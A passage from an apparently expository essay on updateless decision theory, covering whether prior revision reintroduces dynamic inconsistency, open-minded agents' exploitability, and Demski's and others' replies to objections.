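Paying twice is best. Demski presents this as a toy calculation because the losing side has no reason to pay unless the payments are part of a larger agreement.

### Whether revision brings back inconsistency

Eventual Learning restores the conflict between an agent's plans and its later choices that UDT was supposed to remove. In week 10, the agent with the logarithmic rule still judges policies by its beliefs from week 3, so it favors a commitment to pay forever. It can also foresee that it will stop paying in week 1,024, and it would prevent this if it could.

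Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary Bayesian. The Bayesian adds that an agent could avoid the conflict by using a prior that rules out lizards and endless muggings, but it would be deluding itself if the real world doesn't rule them out.

Demski replies that consistency with a prior is only worth having if the prior is good. An agent that starts with a broad prior can notice UDT's trouble with learning just as he can, and may want to modify itself for that reason. He asks what prior we should give an AI if we already knew the correct human values. The Bayesian answer is our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that always gave them equal weight would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. We would want the AI to find out which was right and then use it. Demski thinks we are in the same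 position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

An agent can welcome a revision of this kind in advance. Alice may trust Bob's beliefs more than her own without knowing what they are, and she may likewise trust her own future beliefs. The Bayesian points out that she could then keep her present prior and treat those future beliefs as one more observation, with a policy for each form they might take. Demski doubts that a limited agent can do this, because its future beliefs may be too large and detailed for it to represent now.

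Others may exploit an agent's willingness to revise its prior. If Alice will settle on c = 1/2 once she thinks of reckless predictors, a normal predictor can drive straight at her to make her think of them, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against him. Macé and colleagues considered forbidding revisions that leave the agent open to this, but they prefer to accept the risk because the agent would otherwise drive straight at reckless predictors too.

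Kokotajlo objected that agents would race to do crazy things to shape each other's priors, which is the problem open-mindedness was meant to solve. The reply was that others can gain this way only by making an agent aware of possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the start.

Macé and colleagues say that an open-minded agent might still want to close its mind if revising takes too much computation, if it could lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to agents that revise. The last reason applies to the AI in Slepnev's argument, which must write the program P before anyone knows the digit. The AI might be willing to let P adopt better principles for setting priors. But if P will revise its prior after proving the digit even, P will refuse to pay, and Omega will predict this. The AI would then give up a bet that it values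 at $4,950, so it has a reason to forbid that revision.

To do so, it would have to distinguish revisions that reflect better judgement from those that merely bring back its knowledge of the digit. One reader doubted that any general test could do this, for much the same reason that Soto doubts there is a rule for what to learn. The beliefs an agent comes to endorse are another fact about the world, and somebody could punish the agent for acting on that fact. Demski was willing to assume such cases away in his theorems, as long as the resulting theory still behaved sensibly when they arose. He would have the agent accept repeated offers only some of the time, to gain part of the benefit of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one world. The reader answered that this spreads the choice over many offers, but the agent must still either use or ignore what it has learned for each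 one.
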